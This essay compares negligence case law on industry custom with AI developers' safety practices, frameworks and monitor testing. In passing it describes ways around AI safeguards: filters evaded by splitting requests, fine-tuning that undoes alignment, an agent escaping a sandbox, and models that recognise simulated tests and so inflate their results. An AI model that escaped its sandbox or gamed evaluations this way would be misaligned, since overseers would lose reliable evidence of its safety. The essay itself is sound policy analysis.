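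The UK Supreme Court considered how far an employer can rely on common practice in *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). Mrs Baker started work in a knitting factory in 1971. For 18 years the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over the working day, and she lost a little of her hearing. Hers was one of seven test claims against four employers, and the only one in which the trial judge found that the job had damaged the worker's hearing. He would have awarded her £5,000, but he decided that her employer had done nothing wrong.

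In their defence, the employers relied on a code of practice that the Department of Employment had published in 1972, which set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, noise at 90 decibels carries about three times the energy of noise at 85. The committee that drafted the code had warned that its limits were "not in themselves guaranteed to remove all risk", because some people's ears are more easily damaged than others. By 1976 there were published methods for estimating how many people would be harmed. A 1982 memorandum at Pretty Polly, another of the employers, gave the risk of hearing damage after 40 years as 10% at 85 decibels and 21% at 90.

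Ear protectors were cheap, and nobody disputed that they worked. The trial judge found that cost had never been a good reason not to offer them to workers exposed to noise below 90 decibels. Under the formula C ≤ k × p × L × e, the employers should therefore have lost. The Court of Appeal found against them and held Mrs Baker's employer liable from 1978.

The UK Supreme Court reversed this by three votes to two. Lord Mance, Lord Dyson and Lord Saville held that an average employer could rely on the code until the end of the 1980s, just before new noise regulations took effect. They thought "safe" meant safe by the standards of the time. An expert committee had based the code on the latest research, factory inspectors had concentrated on the 90-decibel limit, and noise engineers had taught it on training courses. Lord Dyson said that an official body's view that a level of risk is acceptable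 is likely to be cogent evidence that an employer can reasonably disregard that risk.

The majority didn't say that following a code is always a defence. Lord Mance called respectable general practice "no more than a factor" to weigh. Lord Dyson thought a code could lose its authority if interested parties had lobbied to weaken it, if everyone in the field had become resigned to the danger, or if it had fallen behind the science.

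Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. Lord Kerr pointed out that the code itself contained the warning, so an employer who relied on the code could hardly claim not to know that some workers were at risk. He was particularly critical of an engineer who had advised employers on how to comply with the code when, in Lord Kerr's view, they should have been asking how to protect their workers.

Lord Mance also made the remark that Fingleton cites against the gross disproportion test. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said that cost could excuse an employer only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between it and the risk. Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that only requires employers to do all that is reasonably practicable. The remark is weaker authority than it sounds. It did not affect the outcome, because the majority had already decided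 that the factory was safe. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before it but not the remark itself, Lord Saville briefly agreed with both judges, and Lord Kerr insisted on gross disproportion.

The case would help AI developers less than they might hope. The size of the risk was roughly known, and ear protectors plainly worked. The employers used the code to settle how much risk was acceptable, not as evidence that ear protectors worked.

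The code also came after the research, whereas AI companies have mostly written their policies before it. In 1963 a government committee on noise advised against early legislation because nobody could yet estimate the effect or cost of a standard. It also worried that employers would treat a minimum standard as all they had to meet, even where the danger was greater. The committee asked for more research, two scientists published a method of predicting hearing loss in 1970, and the code followed in 1972.

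### The tugs without radios

A well-known American judgment gives much less weight to common practice. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Writing for a federal appeals court in *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) found that the barges were in poor condition, with pumps that failed. But he held the tugs responsible too, because they had no working radio receivers and so missed the weather forecasts.

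According to Whitney's abridgement of *The T.J. Hooper* for an economics course, the master of another tow received the morning forecast, noticed the barometer falling and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three more tows followed him in. The evening forecast was worse, and the two tugs would have heard it if they had had proper radio sets.

The judge accepted that reasonable prudence is usually whatever prudent people commonly do. But he added that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". As Whitney's version shows, he found no custom in the industry, although people often cite the case as one in which a court condemned the custom of an entire industry. One line supplied its tugs with receivers and the others left it to their crews. He reasoned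 that if some owners had thought the device necessary, they were right and the rest were "too slack".

That reasoning suits a radio better than an AI monitor. The radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the four tows that sheltered safely behind a breakwater were good evidence of what a forecast could do. But one company's decision to buy a second AI monitor may show only that the company was worried.

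AI's closest equivalent to the tugs' radio may be a written instruction that takes little effort to add and that stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks when the UK AI Security Institute replayed them. Because results with and without the instruction have been compared, a developer that ran hacking tests on the live internet without one would get little sympathy for arguing that its competitors also left it out.

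### What AI developers have in common

Developers do have a common list of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Frontier Mitigations* in 2025. It describes five kinds of mitigation: limiting what a model knows, training its behaviour, detecting and blocking misuse, controlling access, and giving outsiders information and tools to defend themselves. On ONR's ranking, it would count as a written source from an industry body, which ranks below anything a regulator has published.

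It is a catalogue, however, and does not set a level that a safeguard must reach, whereas the noise code set one at 90 decibels. The Frontier Model Forum describes some of the practices as experimental and accepts that other approaches may be equally valid. It also acknowledges their weaknesses. A few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's alignment training. Attackers can get past some filters by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, generally need retraining for each new version of the model.

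The Frontier Model Forum wrote, in discussing alignment training, that the field "currently lacks reliable methods to assess alignment effectiveness". If a company produced this document in court to show that everybody uses RLHF, the prosecutor could quote that sentence against it. Lord Kerr criticised employers in the same position, who had relied on a code that contained its own warning.

Some items on the list, such as restricting a program's permissions and running it in a sandbox, have a longer record because they are ordinary computer security. Developers can adopt them with more confidence than alignment training, which has no comparable record. However, an AI agent that tries to escape a sandbox will test it harder than most software does.

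The companies' written policies have less in common than their safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave reasons and a suggested improvement for each company's score on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

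They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. The table shows the breakdown.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Mitigations and how the company checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

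The columns correspond very roughly to the two court cases. A judge following *Baker* would start from what the average careful company does, while Hand would ask whether any company was already doing better. The difference is large for governance. Industry practice would give either judge little guidance on analysing risks, which includes choosing measurable signs that a mitigation is working, because even the best practice scored only 28%.

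These marks are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as that their scoring involved subjective judgement and that they looked for the presence of commitments, not their quality. Low marks are also to be expected when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risk relative to competitors, which they think could let standards weaken collectively. A court would have good reason to give such a practice little weight, since each company would be citing the others instead of evidence.

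### When everybody copies

Older industries mostly learned their good practice from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can wait to learn this way, because some possible harms are irreversible or global and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards.

The judges in *Baker* took the usual English test of an employer's negligence from *Stokes*. An employer may follow a general practice if others have followed it for a substantial period in similar circumstances "without mishap", unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. AI is far from having such an established practice, because new models arrive every few months and it is hard to find either a substantial period or similar circumstances. The industry can claim that it has had no catastrophe, but that is almost no evidence that its practices are safe.

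Suppose 12 companies each run a model for three years, and each model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year without safeguards. If the safeguards do nothing, the chance of no disaster in those 36 company-years is 0.999³⁶, or 96.5%. If they remove 90% of the risk, the chance is 99.6%, so a clean record is almost equally likely whether or not the safeguards work.

Wide adoption is also weaker evidence when companies copy one another than when each runs its own trial. Suppose half of all proposed filters work, and a company that runs its own trial adopts 80% of the filters that work and 20% of those that don't. If three companies run separate trials and all adopt the same filter, the odds are 64 to 1 that it works. If one company adopts it after a trial and 11 others copy that company, the odds are only 4 to 1, even though the filter has 12 users. If the first company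 adopted it because it sounded sensible, the odds are still even, however many others copied it.

An inspector who hears that everybody uses a safeguard should ask who tested it and on what. The employers in *Baker* could have answered by naming the scientists and the study.

### Practice that produces evidence

People who want to rely on industry practice can reasonably reply that good practice, as ONR defines it, can include testing schedules and methods of analysis, so developers can share ways of finding out whether a safeguard works. The 1972 noise code similarly required employers to measure the noise in their factories as well as reduce it. A code for AI agents could require a developer to test its monitor with planted harmful commands every time it changed the model, publish the share that the monitor caught, and report any real incident. These requirements would be useful even if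 nobody knew beforehand how well the monitor worked.

Some of this already happens. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test their mitigations individually and in combination, using their own staff, outside attackers and cash rewards for finding flaws. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require some developers to test their safeguards or publish how they assess them. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows how reporting can help other developers, who know about the easy-to-add instruction only because the Institute disclosed the attacks and then replayed them.

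In late 2026 two companies went further and let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

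With enough access, these assessors could see what outsiders normally can't, such as records of attempted misuse or what a model does with a safeguard switched off. METR has people at both companies, so it may also learn whether the two are measuring the same thing. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, the assessors are there because the companies agreed to have them. A company would also have a legitimate reason to redact a detailed account of how a monitor fails, since it would help attackers, but other developers would then lose the part they could learn most from. Two companies don't make an industry practice, though Hand found tug owners negligent for lacking radios when only one line had fitted its tugs with them.

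English law gives companies a reason not to study a risk too closely, because those that understand it better than their peers may have to act sooner. In *Baker*, Courtaulds (the parent company of one of the employers) had set up a noise committee in the early 1980s, and Pretty Polly had worked through the risk figures. The trial judge found that these two understood the danger below 90 decibels better than most, so they should have offered ear protection from 1985, while average employers had until 1990. He admitted that it was not attractive to treat companies with safety departments worse than "those who wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance objected that the two companies had no new facts, only a stricter view of what to do about the old ones, and would have given them until 1990 too. Lord Dyson disagreed, and the 1985 date stood because there was no majority for Lord Mance's view.

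A developer that tests its monitor and finds it weak is in much the same position as Courtaulds. One that never tests can plead average knowledge, unless the court follows *Harris*, where British Rail lost partly because it had never run the trial its own staff had called for. Requiring every developer to test would largely solve this problem, because a company that hasn't tested would then be below average and couldn't use its ignorance as a defence. That is a strong reason for a regulator to put testing into an approved code, even before it can say which safeguards the code should require.

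Such a code could still mislead everyone if all developers ran the same simulated test and their models had learned to recognise it. Every company would then report the same inflated result, and each result would seem to confirm the others. To prevent this, the regulator would have to change the tests often and vary them between companies, which would make the results harder to compare.
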